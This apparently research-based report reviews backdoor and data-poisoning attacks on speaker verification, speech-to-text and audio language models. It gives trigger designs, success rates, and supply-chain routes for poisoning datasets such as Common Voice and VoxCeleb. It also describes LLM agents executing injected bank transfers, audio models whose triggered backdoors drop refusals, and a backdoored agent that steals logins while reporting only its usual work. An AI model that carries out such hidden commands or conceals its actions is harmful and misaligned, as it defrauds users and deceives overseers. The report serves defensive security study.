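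The choice of sentence made almost no difference to the attack's success. Five versions of D-Vector, each poisoned with a different sentence, accepted the clip for 98.4% to 100% of targets. A model poisoned with one sentence also accepted the same artificial voice reading other sentences. Asking callers for a new phrase would therefore not reliably stop this attack.

Sound quality was more of a problem. For the results above, Guo and colleagues fed digital files straight into the models, which they call an attack "over the line". They also played the clip from a loudspeaker to an iPhone up to a metre away and tested the recordings on four models. Most success rates were above 80%, and they hardly changed with distance.

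The team had no real verification service to call for the telephone test, so they played the clip into one phone, recorded it on another and ran the recording through the models. The attack became much weaker unless they had prepared the poisoned clips by adding noise and removing the frequencies that a phone line cuts out. With this preparation, they report success rates of about 80% on all six models, but they also give an average of just over 60% for the telephone attack. The lower figure may include the tests without preparation. Either way, the test shows that the clip can still fool the models after a phone call, but it doesn't cover the other checks a bank might make.

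### Finding a sound-alike for one victim

These experiments are from 2023 or earlier. In a 2025 study, Fortier and colleagues used a much larger training set and tested whether an attacker could target particular people. Their triggers were everyday clicks, such as those of a pen or computer mouse, inserted at random points in a recording.

They first tested the attack on speaker identification. One click aimed at one training speaker succeeded 97.5% of the time, even though they had poisoned less than 1% of the recordings. With 50 clicks aimed at 50 speakers, the average success rate fell to between 60% and 69%, depending on how loud the clicks were, and the rates for individual clicks ranged from 46% to 95%. The model's accuracy on clean recordings fell only from 92.2% to about 91.1%.

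They also tested one click with 20 different targets, and the model had no way to tell which speaker the click was meant to trigger. It named the intended speaker 5.1% of the time and one of the other 19 targets 94.7% of the time. Zhai and colleagues ran into the same conflict when they used a single tone for every speaker.

Fortier and colleagues looked for the training speaker whose voice was most like the victim's. If the victim, Maria, sounds like a training speaker called Anna, the attacker can poison the training data to link a click to Anna. Any impostor who plays the click then gets a voiceprint close to Anna's, which may be close enough to Maria's to pass as her.

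The test most favourable to the attacker compared 1,211 enrolled people with all 5,994 training speakers and kept the 20 closest pairs, which had similarities of 0.75 to 0.98. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for several pairs with similarities above 0.80, but it failed for some others that were just as close. A harder test paired each of 20 training speakers, chosen in advance, with the nearest enrolled person. The similarities were only 0.33 to 0.73, and most of the success rates were below 20%.

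The harder test is closer to what most customers would face, because the typical enrolled person's nearest match had a similarity of 0.50 to 0.70. Fortier and colleagues say pairs above 0.80 are rare. Kamel and colleagues describe a similar limit for a backdoor that used voice conversion. It succeeded 99.94% of the time with a poisoning rate of 1%, but became much less effective when the voiceprints of the training and test speakers didn't match.

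The attacker also needs a recording of Maria to find her sound-alike, and must choose her as a victim before the developer trains the model. Someone who already has a good recording of her could clone her voice without poisoning anything, so the attack is hard to justify against one ordinary customer. It might suit an attacker who wants lasting access and expects the bank to be good at detecting cloned speech, because the impostor can use a natural voice and a click.

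Fortier and colleagues did not test MASTERKEY, so their results don't refute it. They poisoned a separate set of speakers for each click, while Guo and colleagues put one voice into everybody's recordings. But nobody in these studies has shown that MASTERKEY works on a collection as large and varied as VoxCeleb2.

### Speech that swells and fades

The newest triggers are harder to hear, but they have not solved the enrolment problem. Cai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (2026), make a recording grow louder and softer in a slow, regular pattern. They multiply the sound at each time t by a wave:

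volume at time t = average level + depth × sin(2π × number of cycles × t / length of recording)

The other trigger varies the frequency of the speech using a wave that speeds up and slows down. The pattern runs through the whole recording, so the attacker doesn't have to place a sound at the right moment. Thirty volunteers judged that 96.6% of the clips with changes in loudness and 90.6% of those with changes in frequency were natural.

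With a poisoning rate of 5%, the loudness trigger succeeded 94.8% to 98.0% of the time across four models and two collections, and the frequency trigger succeeded 97.1% to 99.2% of the time. When the team played the clips through a computer speaker in an ordinary room, the averages fell to 81% and 83%. In a test that left the labels correct, the averages were 76% and 77%, despite a higher poisoning rate of 9%.

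The paper's experiments test identification among known speakers, although its opening example is an outsider getting into a bank. The target is in the training data, so the results show only that a model can learn the pattern and link it to a name. An attacker could perhaps use the pattern in place of Fortier's clicks, but the success rate would depend on how closely Maria resembled the target.

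Even for identification, the results depend on the set-up. The November 2026 study *GDBack* retested the loudness trigger at the same poisoning rate, on 251 speakers and three-second clips. The trigger succeeded between 61.3% and 97.8% of the time. The results differed most from those of Cai and colleagues for a model called RawNet3 trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, with a success rate of 61.3% compared with their 96.6%. The padding trigger succeeded only 25.6% of the time on the same model and data, though at half its original poisoning rate.

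GDBack's own timing-based trigger had an average success rate of 97.0% in digital tests. When 200 clips for each of three models were played from a smartphone to a computer a metre away, the success rate was 99.0% on one model, 96.5% on another and 78.0% on RawNet3, which works from the raw sound instead of a spectrogram. Echo harmed ordinary recognition more than it harmed the backdoor. In a simulated room with a strong echo, one poisoned model identified 40.2% of genuine speakers correctly, while the trigger worked 82.0% of the time.

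### Mixing two people in one account

All these attacks corrupt a model before the victim enrols. An attacker who can access the recordings that represent Maria doesn't need a trigger or a sound-alike, because those recordings are labelled with her name.

Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, tested data poisoning on a model called Deep Speaker. After training it to 95% accuracy, they registered new users with ten recordings each. For some users, they replaced five of the ten recordings with an attacker's and kept the victim's name on all ten. They then trained the model further on the new accounts.

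The poisoned model matched both the victim and the attacker to the victim's account more than 90% of the time. Its overall accuracy stayed about the same, even when 10% of the users were victims. The victim can still log in, so nothing seems wrong. If the attacker had replaced all ten of Maria's recordings, she would have been locked out and might have complained.

The reason lies in the loss. Deep Speaker's training compares two recordings from the same account with one from a different account. For a poisoned account, the loss becomes:

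loss = max(distance(victim, attacker) − distance(victim, another user) + margin, 0)

Because the victim's and attacker's recordings have the same label, the model lowers this loss by moving the representations of their voices closer together. The two people don't have to sound alike to begin with. Li and colleagues included both similar and dissimilar pairs of voices.

Many verification systems don't retrain at enrolment and only store the average of the customer's voiceprints. Li and colleagues did not test such systems, but the earlier example can illustrate the likely effect. Suppose again that Maria and the attacker have a similarity of 0.25, and that all recordings of one person give the same voiceprint. If half of the recordings are the attacker's, the average has a similarity of √((1 + 0.25) / 2), or 0.79, with each of them. Both would pass a threshold of 0.4, or even 0.75.

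A smaller share of false recordings might not be enough. If one in ten recordings came from the attacker, the attacker's similarity to the average would be 0.35, which is below the threshold of 0.4. With two in ten, it would be 0.46, which passes. With a stricter threshold, the attacker would have to replace more recordings. Real recordings of one person vary, so the actual scores would be lower.

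Li and colleagues replaced half of each victim's recordings. Victims made up at most 10% of the users, so the attacker's recordings would be no more than about 5% of the total for the new accounts. Even so, the main criticism of the experiment is about the amount of replacement. Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, call it unrealistic because, on their reading, it assumes that an attacker controls up to 50% of the training data. They use 5% in their own work.

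The better objection is that Li and colleagues assume the attacker has already broken into the victim's home network. The attacker shows the victim a false request to update their voice registration, then replaces some of the recordings on their way to the company. This requires a separate break-in for every victim, whereas MASTERKEY could expose all of a bank's customers at once. A customer who enrols during an ordinary phone call would also not be sending files over a home network.

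### Interfering while someone enrols

An attacker can also corrupt the sound as the victim speaks, without changing the files. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a 2024 attack that adds ultrasound during enrolment to create a hidden trigger for the victim's account. Differences between microphones make the trigger unreliable, and the attacker has to get the ultrasound to the victim's device while the victim enrols.

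FenceSitter, a 2022 attack, also takes place during enrolment. In their comparison of earlier methods, Guo and colleagues report that it worked both with digital files and over the air, but they list no success over a telephone line. They note that the attacker needs a recording of the victim. They also class the attack as requiring some knowledge of the verification system, although the FenceSitter paper's title calls it "black-box", meaning that it works without access to the model's internals.

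## What can a poisoned speech model do when it feeds an AI agent?

A poisoned speech-to-text model can output any sentence its attacker chooses, whereas a poisoned spoken-command recogniser can only pick the wrong entry from its list and a poisoned verification model can only accept the wrong person. The difference matters most when the transcript goes to an AI agent, a language model that can operate other software. Agents act through tool calls, which are structured messages such as "transfer this sum to that account". If a transcript contains an order that nobody spoke, the agent may carry it out.

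### Why an agent trusts the transcript

Most voice agents are chained pipelines in which the language model receives only a transcript of what the caller says, as Mishra, Kumar and colleagues explain in *MTVA-Bench* (2026). In their example, someone phones a courier to move a delivery, and speech-to-text gets one digit of the tracking number wrong. The agent sends that number to the courier's system, gets an error, and then tells the caller that everything is confirmed.

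Some agents can already make changes that cost money. The survey *Voice Agents: From Auditory Intelligence to Auditory Agency* (2026) describes a Yuma product that identifies a caller, finds their order, asks for spoken confirmation and then changes the address, cancels the order or issues a refund. The description comes from the vendor, and the survey notes that nobody has independently tested how accurately the agent checks whether it is authorized to act.

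A false sentence in a transcript also carries the user's authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers or users, and that each source's level of authority settles conflicts between them. Words that a poisoned model adds to a transcript reach the agent inside the user's message, so the agent has no obvious reason to trust them less than the rest. OpenAI's developer guide advises choosing how the agent handles sound and then designing the rest of the workflow as one would for text. That is sensible for most purposes, but it treats a transcript like something the user typed.

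In a chained pipeline, the agent can't check the transcript against the audio. If the company keeps only the transcript, its records will show the customer asking for the transfer, and the customer will struggle to prove otherwise.

An audio language model processes the customer's speech directly, so the transcript in the log may come from a separate model. For its real-time voice models, OpenAI uses a separate speech-to-text model and warns that the transcript "may diverge somewhat from the model's interpretation". This separation helps an investigator, because a backdoor in the agent's model wouldn't affect the model that writes the transcript. But OpenAI (2025) has also shown developers how to have the voice model write its own transcript, which avoids inconsistencies between the two models and leaves the investigator without an independent transcript.

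Ordinary mistakes can hide an attack. In *SpeechGym* (2026), agents misheard a value in 32% of spoken test runs, compared with 2% of text runs for the same kind of error. Tool errors rose from 26% with text to 42% with speech. An agent's spoken reply is also unreliable evidence of what it did. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested eleven commercial voice agents on 3,300 calls about payment cards and found at least 27 clear mismatches between what an agent said and what it did.

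### False commands for a robot

*Hidden in Plain Sound*, a 2024 experiment on Whisper, describes an early version of this problem. Bartolini and colleagues imagined a laboratory vehicle that follows spoken instructions. Its developer fine-tunes Whisper (trains it further) on a downloaded set of recordings, some of which an attacker has poisoned with factory sounds and false commands.

Seven people recorded 100 instructions each for the test. With 5% of the training examples poisoned, a trigger placed just before or after speech produced the false command about 90% of the time. Longer commands such as "move forward and stop" weren't clearly harder to plant than short ones such as "reboot". The poisoning changed the model's word error rate by less than half a percentage point.

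The team used the smallest version of Whisper and tested with digital files, not in a real vehicle. One trigger, the sound of a hydraulic lift, worked barely 60% of the time on its own, perhaps because it resembled the background noise in the training data. The attacker also still needs the right sound to reach the microphone while the vehicle is in use.

### One person's voice as the trigger

Krčo and colleagues removed that last requirement in October 2026. Their trigger is the ordinary voice of a particular person, such as a chief executive or a journalist. The poisoned model transcribes other people's speech more or less normally and produces the attacker's text when the target speaks. The attacker doesn't have to play a sound, alter a recording or know when the target is talking.

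The attacker must control the model's fine-tuning, as a malicious employee or a compromised supplier might. The attacker first trains the model to tell speakers apart, which ordinary training discourages, while it continues to transcribe. The attacker then trains it on recordings of the target paired with false transcripts, mixed with other people's speech paired with normal transcripts.

The first stage makes information already in the model easier to use. Even without this stage, a simple classifier could tell the target from other people with about 98% accuracy by reading the last layer of Whisper's encoder. After both stages, the difference between the target and everyone else had become the main pattern in that layer. Copying the activity of one late layer from the two-stage model into a model that had skipped the first stage produced the false text for 12 of 16 recordings on which the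 latter model's own backdoor had failed.

The main target was the actor Judi Dench. The team used two minutes of her real speech and added 18 minutes of cloned speech, then tested the models on real recordings from other sessions. The first test measured how often the model wrote "I am hacked" in place of whatever she said. Whisper-medium did so 72.6% of the time when the team used only the real speech and 90.2% when they added the clones.

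The table below also gives results for four other actors and for FLEURS, a public speech collection that the team kept out of training. The last two columns are for the models that target Dench.

| Model | Success, Dench | Average success, four other actors | False activations on FLEURS | Word error rate on FLEURS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 59.8% | 0% | 6.7% → 13.2% |
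| Parakeet | 97.0% | 61.9% | 0% | 9.2% → 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 5.9% → 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 9.9% → 26.3% |

Whisper and Parakeet are speech-to-text models, and the two Qwen models are audio language models. Dench was an unusually easy target for all four. Two other audio language models, Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral, also averaged below 20% on the other actors. The rate for Whisper-large was much higher, at 86.8%, so the results don't suggest that bigger speech-to-text models are safer.

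A developer would probably notice the backdoor in the Qwen models, which transcribed about a fifth to a quarter of the FLEURS recordings as "I am hacked" even though none of them came from Dench. Each of these mistakes replaces an entire transcript, which would account for nearly all of the increase in the models' word error rates. Whisper-medium had no false activations on FLEURS, but its error rate still doubled, so the fine-tuning itself must have harmed its transcription. Parakeet came closest to having a backdoor that a developer might miss.

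On other celebrities' recordings, the false-positive rate was 1.7% for Whisper-medium, 0% for Parakeet and 3.8% for each Qwen model. Similar voices caused more false positives for some targets. With Naomi Watts as the target, Whisper-medium misfired on 10.9% of recordings from the 16 people whose voiceprints were closest to hers. But similarity doesn't fully explain the misfires. With Dench as the target, Whisper-large misfired on 22 recordings from speakers with her accent, all from the same two people.

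Background noise reduced the success rate for Dench on Whisper-medium only to 81.4%, and a moderate echo only to 83.5%. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced it to an average of 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across the three training runs, so the backdoor must have worked almost every time in one run and almost never in another. An attacker targeting a telephone agent would have to test the finished model over a phone line.

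### From a transcript to a $5,000 transfer

Krčo and colleagues next trained Whisper-medium and the smaller Qwen model to add an order for a $5,000 bank transfer to every transcript of Dench's speech. They passed the transcripts, as user messages, to four unmodified language models acting as agents in a simulated bank. A program checked whether each agent made the transfer.

| Speech model | Transcripts with the order | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Claude Opus |
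|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 93.2% | 57.3% | 70.8% | 47.9% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 48.9% | 76.0% |

The percentages for the agents count only transcripts that contained the order. Multiplying them by the share of transcripts that contained it gives a rough estimate for all of Dench's recordings. With Whisper-medium, about 77% of the recordings would lead Opus to make a transfer, and 45% would lead Haiku to make one. With Qwen, the estimates range from 38% for Haiku to 73% for GPT-4o.

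The paper's abstract gives different figures. In the abstract, the order appeared in 96.9% of the target's transcripts and the agents carried out the harmful action in up to 87.5% of cases, although GPT-4o reached 94.8% in the detailed results. The abstract's percentages equal 31 and 28 out of 32, and 32 was the most transcripts the team gave an agent from one training run. The abstract's figures may therefore come from single runs, while the table shows averages over three.

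GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are a weak guide to the agents that companies use now. Better judgement might not solve the problem, because an agent is meant to do what its user asks. A newer agent might question a transfer unrelated to the rest of the request, but an attacker could choose an order that fits the target's usual business. Asking the user to confirm may not help if the same poisoned model transcribes the answer.

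One successful transfer could be enough for the attacker. False positives matter more here than with "I am hacked". Whisper-medium added the order to 1.7% of other people's recordings and Qwen to 3.3%. At the lower rate, a service that handles 1,000 requests a day would add about 17 false orders, and customers would soon complain. An attacker would have a better chance with a system that serves few people besides the target, such as an executive's personal assistant.

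A backdoor in the agent leaves different evidence from one in the speech model. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that behaves normally until a chosen year, then steals login details while doing its usual work and mentions only that work in its reply. Someone who compared the user's request with the agent's tool calls could find the extra call. If the speech model is poisoned instead, the transcript contains a request for the transfer and the agent's calls match it, so an investigator would need the original recording to find the discrepancy.

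### Changing a single word

An added order looks out of place to anyone who reads the transcript. In a subtler test, Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of Dench's statements by adding or removing a negation, so that "I didn't approve it" might become "I did approve it". The poisoned model made the intended change in 35.0% of the recordings where one was possible, while an unpoisoned model did so by accident in 3.4%.

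This is harder to learn than a fixed phrase because the right change depends on the sentence. Without the first stage of training, success fell to 12.6%. The backdoor also damaged ordinary transcription more, raising the word error rate on FLEURS from 6.7% to 19.7%.

In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) measured how much such small changes affect an agent when no attacker is involved. They changed one detail at a time in the transcripts of 210 requests. Adding or removing a negation lowered the share of correct tool calls by 25.7 percentage points, and changing a number lowered it by 21.9. Changing a minor word, such as "the" to "a", lowered it by only 2.9.

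A negation therefore matters far more than a typical word, but only 58 of the 210 changed requests (28%) turned a correct action into a wrong one. If both rates applied to the same system, a backdoor that succeeded 35% of the time would cause a wrong action in about one request in ten. The real figure could be quite different, since Wang and colleagues used other requests and a small language model. Their results suggest that changing amounts or account numbers would be nearly as harmful, though Krčo and colleagues didn't test that.

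### Which part carries the backdoor

An attacker might also publish a single poisoned part for developers to build into their own audio language models. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, tested this on a small system with the usual three parts: an encoder for the sound, a connector and a language model. The trigger was a typewriter click. One backdoor made the system transcribe any speech as "This is a malicious sentence", and another made it describe the speaker as angry.

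When all three parts were trained on poisoned data, the transcription backdoor worked 99.2% of the time and the emotion backdoor 93.7%. Poisoning only the encoder was almost as effective, at 95.9% and 90.1%, while poisoning only the language model gave 0% and 57.1%. The later parts can use a trigger only if some trace of it gets through the encoder.

The team then put the poisoned encoder into a new system and trained the other two parts on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. The transcription backdoor stopped working completely. The encoder still produced unusual numbers when the audio contained the click, but the newly trained connector turned them into almost the same numbers as for speech without it. The emotion backdoor still worked in 63.5% of tests. Fortier and colleagues suggest that this is because emotions are ambiguous, and a frightened voice can pass for an angry one,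 so clean data contradicts that backdoor less strongly.

This is fairly good news for agents that act on words, but the attack was simple and the language model was tiny. The backdoor in Yun and colleagues' altered foundation models persisted after adaptation, but it garbled speech rather than inserting a chosen command. Neither experiment shows that a poisoned encoder can carry a specific false instruction into a system that someone else trains on clean data.

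### Audio language models that stop refusing

In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make audio language models answer spoken questions that the models should refuse, such as requests for help with fraud or malware. They added triggers to 5% of their safety-training examples and replaced the refusals with harmful answers. The three models they attacked, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, are now old.

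Changing the speed or emotion of the speech triggered the backdoor every time on all three models in the main test. Background noise triggered it 88.7% of the time on average, and volume only 4.9%. Without the speed, emotion or noise trigger, the poisoned models still refused at least 97.9% of harmful questions, so a routine safety test would probably not reveal the backdoor.

Accent triggers had success rates from 34.3% to 78.2% in the main test. On AdvBench, another set of harmful questions, the success rate was 53.0%, but those models also failed to refuse about 45% of the questions without the accent, so the trigger made little difference.

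Lin and colleagues tested the model's answers, not tool calls. In an agent with the same kind of backdoor, someone who knew the trigger could get the model to accept a forbidden request by speaking quickly. Unlike Krčo and colleagues' attacker, that person would have to speak to the agent or play it a recording.

### Attempts to remove the backdoor

Voice activity detection, which cuts out sound that isn't speech, works well against some triggers. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks triggered by background noise from 88.7% to 1.3%, but attacks triggered by fast speech still worked 83.3% of the time. In the Whisper experiment, it stopped nearly all attacks triggered by finger snaps or the hydraulic lift. It was least effective against a car horn just after speech, where the success rate fell only from about 90% to 60%. The settings that Bartolini and colleagues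 recommend also raised the word error rate from 1% to 4%. Voice activity detection doesn't help when the trigger is the user's voice, because it has to let that voice through.

Lin and colleagues also tried blending the poisoned model with a clean one. This removed the emotion and noise triggers from Qwen2-Audio without weakening its refusals. But Qwen2.5-Omni began to give irrelevant answers, and its rate of correct refusals fell to between 0.1% and 22%, depending on the trigger.

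A developer can also search the training data for poisoned examples. One standard method sorts the encoder's outputs into two groups, in the hope that one will contain the poison. When Fortier and colleagues tried it, the recordings mostly separated into men's and women's voices. Sorting them into four groups isolated the poison, but a real defender wouldn't know in advance that four was the right number.

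One possible defence against a backdoor triggered by a voice is to disguise every speaker's voice before the audio reaches the model. Krčo and colleagues tested two anonymisers, one that alters the voice and one that regenerates the speech in a different voice. On Whisper-medium, the backdoor triggered by Dev Patel's voice worked on only 7.3% of his recordings with the first anonymiser and on none with the second. When the team added anonymised recordings of the target speaker to the poisoned training data, success rose to 74.0% and 64.4%, respectively. They report no false-positive rate for other people's anonymised speech, so the new backdoor may be reacting partly to the anonymiser, which would make it misfire on many other users.

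Fine-tuning on clean speech was the most effective defence for Whisper-medium. It cut the success rates of the backdoors for Patel and Watts from 55.4% and 66.4% to 2.3% or less, even when the clean speech included no recordings of the target. A company that adapts Whisper to its own vocabulary might remove such a backdoor without knowing it was there.

The attack was harder to remove from the smaller Qwen model. Training on recordings from the European Parliament lowered the average success rate only from about 46% to 32%. Training on celebrity interviews without the target reduced it to 2.8% for Patel but left it at 30.2% for Watts. Adding the target's own speech with correct transcripts brought both rates to zero, but a developer would have to know whose voice was the trigger.

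## How likely is a poisoning attack outside the laboratory, and how far would it spread?

Researchers who test poisoning usually start with the bad recordings already in the training set or the poisoned model in a developer's hands. A real attacker has to get the recordings or model there first, and how hard that is depends on where a company gets its data and models. Some sources accept recordings from anyone, while others accept them only from paid workers.

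### Recordings from volunteers

Common Voice, a Mozilla project, collects speech from the public. It has 30,000 hours from 750,000 contributors in more than 140 languages, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Mozilla Common Voice* (2025). *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025), an audit by Google researchers, reports that volunteers supply the sentences, read them aloud and review one another's recordings. They can do this without an account, according to an older description, the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Mozilla Common Voice dataset*.

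Two reviewers usually decide whether Common Voice accepts a clip. If they disagree, a third breaks the tie, as the project forum thread *How does validating/ voting work, exactly?* explains. They vote on whether the recording matches the text, so a wrong label gets through only if two reviewers are careless or dishonest. But honest reviewers could accept a clip with the right words and a trigger such as birdsong in the background, because the text would still be correct. Common Voice therefore seems most open to clean-label attacks.

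The amount of checking varies by language. The table uses the English and Japanese datasheets for Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026).

| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Clips | 2,574,404 | 584,432 |
| Speakers | 99,724 | 7,813 |
| Accepted | 73.1% | 51.3% |
| Rejected | 12.1% | 9.4% |
| Undecided | 14.9% | 39.3% |

Xin and colleagues give crowdsourcing as their example of how a malicious participant could upload poisoned recordings. Their main experiment, with rain and other everyday sounds, poisoned 5% of the clips. An attacker would need about 94,000 clips, or 138 hours of speech, to reach 5% of the accepted English clips in Common Voice, and each clip would need two favourable votes. In Japanese, about 15,000 clips, or 19 hours, would be enough. Koffas and colleagues' attack with an ultrasonic tone needed at most 80 poisoned clips, or seven minutes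 of audio at the average English clip length. Whether one person could carry out the attack therefore depends on whether it requires a certain share of poisoned clips or only a certain number.

Reviewers have many clips to check. *Release live*, the 2026 announcement of version 26.0, reports about 593,000 additional clips, which would take almost 1.2 million votes to settle. Some reviewers are paid through Effect Alpha, an online piecework platform whose Common Voice tasks include both recording clips and checking other people's. An attacker with several worker accounts might be able to record clips and also check them.

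Volunteer reviewers already receive many bad recordings. In September 2026, a volunteer called Libra reported in *Low Quality Russian Script Speech dataset. Synthesized voices* that 40–50% of the 100 to 200 Russian clips they had checked were computer-generated. A project representative replied that synthetic voices were not welcome, asked volunteers to vote against them and promised to discuss ways to prevent them. In 2024, another reviewer, norimaki, estimated in *Concerns about low quality Japanese voice data* that 30–40% of about 1,000 Japanese clips were of poor quality, some of them deliberate spam such as singing and laughing.

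Neither reviewer took a random sample or found signs of an attack. Norimaki suspected that some of the clips were class assignments, and a Russian contributor had thought synthetic voices were a feature that would help the assistants Alice and Siri understand each other. Both reviewers described clips still under review, so their reports show how easily people can submit bad recordings but not how many get accepted.

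### Speech from online video

Many verification models are trained on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. Its larger part has more than a million clips of 6,112 people, according to Oxford VGG's *VoxCeleb Dataset*. Software assigned most of the labels, using the videos' titles and the faces in them.

This method sometimes mislabels speakers. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) examined 16 pairs of clips that were labeled as the same speaker but that winning systems had classified as different speakers. The label was wrong in 12 of them. Four of the errors involved different people with the same name, and eight involved siblings who appeared in videos titled with a celebrity's name. The 12 errors make up only 0.006% of the 208,008 pairs in the test, but there could be other wrong labels that the winning systems accepted. An earlier data-cleaning paper,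 *Simple Attention Module based Speaker Verification with Iterative noisy label detection* (2021), shows clips filed under one speaker in which the faces clearly belong to different people.

An attacker could exploit such a process by uploading videos with a celebrity's name in the title before somebody collects a new dataset. That might link one voice to one wrong name. It would be a poor way to carry out MASTERKEY, which failed on one model unless at least 75% of the training speakers had poisoned recordings. Researchers usually train on 5,994 speakers from VoxCeleb's larger part, and 75% of that is about 4,500 people.

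Attackers can also tamper with a collection after its release. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied collections of images, not speech. Many of these consist only of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, which anyone could buy and use to serve different images to everyone who downloaded the collection afterward. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

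Carlini and colleagues bought a few of the domains and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no false images. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified an image of their choice 60% of the time.

Three of the collections in the study pair photographs of faces with names, which makes them the closest equivalent to VoxCeleb. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.17% to 0.61% of each, depending on the collection. Two of the three came with checksums, short codes computed from each file that reveal any change to it, but nearly all the available download programs did not check them.

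Speech collections from YouTube are harder to alter in this way. VoxCeleb also publishes a list of addresses and timestamps, with checksums for the list but not for the videos, and users of a newer collection, VoxTube, each download the audio from YouTube. But all these addresses are on YouTube's domain, which an attacker can't buy. Taking over a channel wouldn't help much either, because YouTube gives every upload a new address and the attacker couldn't put a different video at the old one. A collection of podcasts from thousands of small websites would be much closer to the image collections in how easily it could be altered.

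Attackers could also poison speech data through YouTube subtitles. Microsoft's *Russian Open Speech To Text* describes a public collection that includes more than two million clips whose transcripts come from these subtitles. People who upload videos can write their own subtitles, so they could place a trigger in the audio and a false command in the text, as Bartolini and colleagues did with Whisper. The page rates the annotation of these clips at 95%. If that means one transcript in twenty has a mistake, a few hundred deliberate errors would be hard to find.

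### Paid speakers and outside contractors

A company that buys recordings probably doesn't know who made them. For Appen's *English (United States) scripted sentences*, a 244-hour dataset for sale, people read sentences into their own smartphones, 96 in each session. The sentences included the kind of commands people give to devices. Someone would have to complete 11 sessions to supply 1,000 poisoned clips. Effect AI (2026) has released a free English dataset recorded entirely by workers on its platform.

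The seller has much more power than any single speaker. An employee who prepares the files can change labels in bulk and so carry out any attack that requires only control of the data. The buyer can check a sample, but it is unlikely to include many of the poisoned clips. If 80 of 100,000 clips are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 55% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer still has to notice what is wrong with it.

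Companies also hire people to write transcripts and produce examples for fine-tuning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that an attacker could infiltrate this workforce, though researchers have studied this less than poisoning through the public web. Infiltration may be the more serious risk for speech, because transcribers write the labels and fine-tuning sets are small.

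The Mozilla Foundation lists "data poisoning" among the technical measures its marketplace, the Mozilla Data Collective, uses to protect datasets from misuse, along with watermarks and scans of new releases. This is presumably meant to spoil the data for people who take it without permission, but it would also spoil the data for an authorized developer who got a poisoned copy by mistake.

### Customers' own requests

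Amazon trains Alexa partly on what customers say to it, so in principle any customer can add to the training data. Amazon's software or staff transcribe the recordings, so customers can't write the labels and an attacker is again mainly limited to clean-label attacks. One customer's requests are also a tiny part of the total, but people check only a small sample for errors and might miss a deliberate trigger.

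Customers usually have less influence over a speaker verification model. Kamel and colleagues object to experiments in which the attacker adds recordings under the victim's name, because providers typically train the model offline, separately from customers' data. An attacker can still corrupt one customer's enrolment, but that affects only that customer unless the provider retrains the model on it.

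This would change with federated training, in which each user's device trains a copy of the model and sends back changes to the model instead of recordings, so the company never hears the audio behind a change. Kamel and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls fewer than 10% of the devices could slow the training and make the final model less accurate. Filtering out unusual changes might not help, since changes from people with uncommon voices also look unusual.

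### A ready-made model

Publishing a poisoned model gives the attacker the most freedom. Someone who publishes a modified copy of Whisper controls its training completely, so they can use methods that aren't possible with poisoned recordings alone, such as the two-stage training that Krčo and colleagues used to make a particular person's voice the trigger. No reviewer votes on individual recordings, and the developer who downloads the model receives only the model's weights, which nobody can interpret by reading them.

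The attacker still has to persuade developers to use that copy instead of the original, perhaps by claiming it handles a certain language or accent better. An employee of the original developer, or someone who broke into that developer's account, could skip this step.

Retraining often weakens or removes a backdoor, as it did with Krčo's backdoor in Whisper-medium and the one Fortier used to produce false transcripts. Yun and colleagues' backdoor survived retraining, but it only garbled speech. A company that uses a downloaded model unchanged is therefore at greater risk than one that trains it further.

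### Has anyone done it?

Neither Kamel and colleagues nor Carlini and colleagues describe a confirmed poisoning of a deployed voice system. Kamel and colleagues reviewed 86 studies from a search covering January 2010 to March 2026, and the real crimes they recount are all impersonations. These include a $35 million fraud in 2020 against a bank in the United Arab Emirates and a $25 million fraud in 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with fake versions of several executives. However, they searched for research on attacks rather than for incidents. They also excluded studies of speech recognition with no identity check, so their survey provides little evidence about voice assistants.

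Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. They also looked for signs of their own method by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In a collection of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain, which belonged to a domain trader and returned an advertisement for every request. They found none in LAION-400M. This is better evidence than a lack of news reports, but it covers only one method and two image collections.

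A backdoor could go undetected because its effects look like an ordinary mistake or a genuine customer's call. Few companies have both the original training data and the skills to trace a strange error back to it, and a bank that found a backdoor this way might not disclose it.

Still, the lack of known cases is some evidence that criminals are not regularly making money from poisoned voice models. Victims of voice cloning would also prefer to keep quiet, yet several of those frauds became public because large sums went missing. If poisoning regularly caused such losses, some of them would probably have become public too. The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that someone has planted but not yet used, or one aimed at a single official's dictation software.

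### Does a larger training set dilute the poison?

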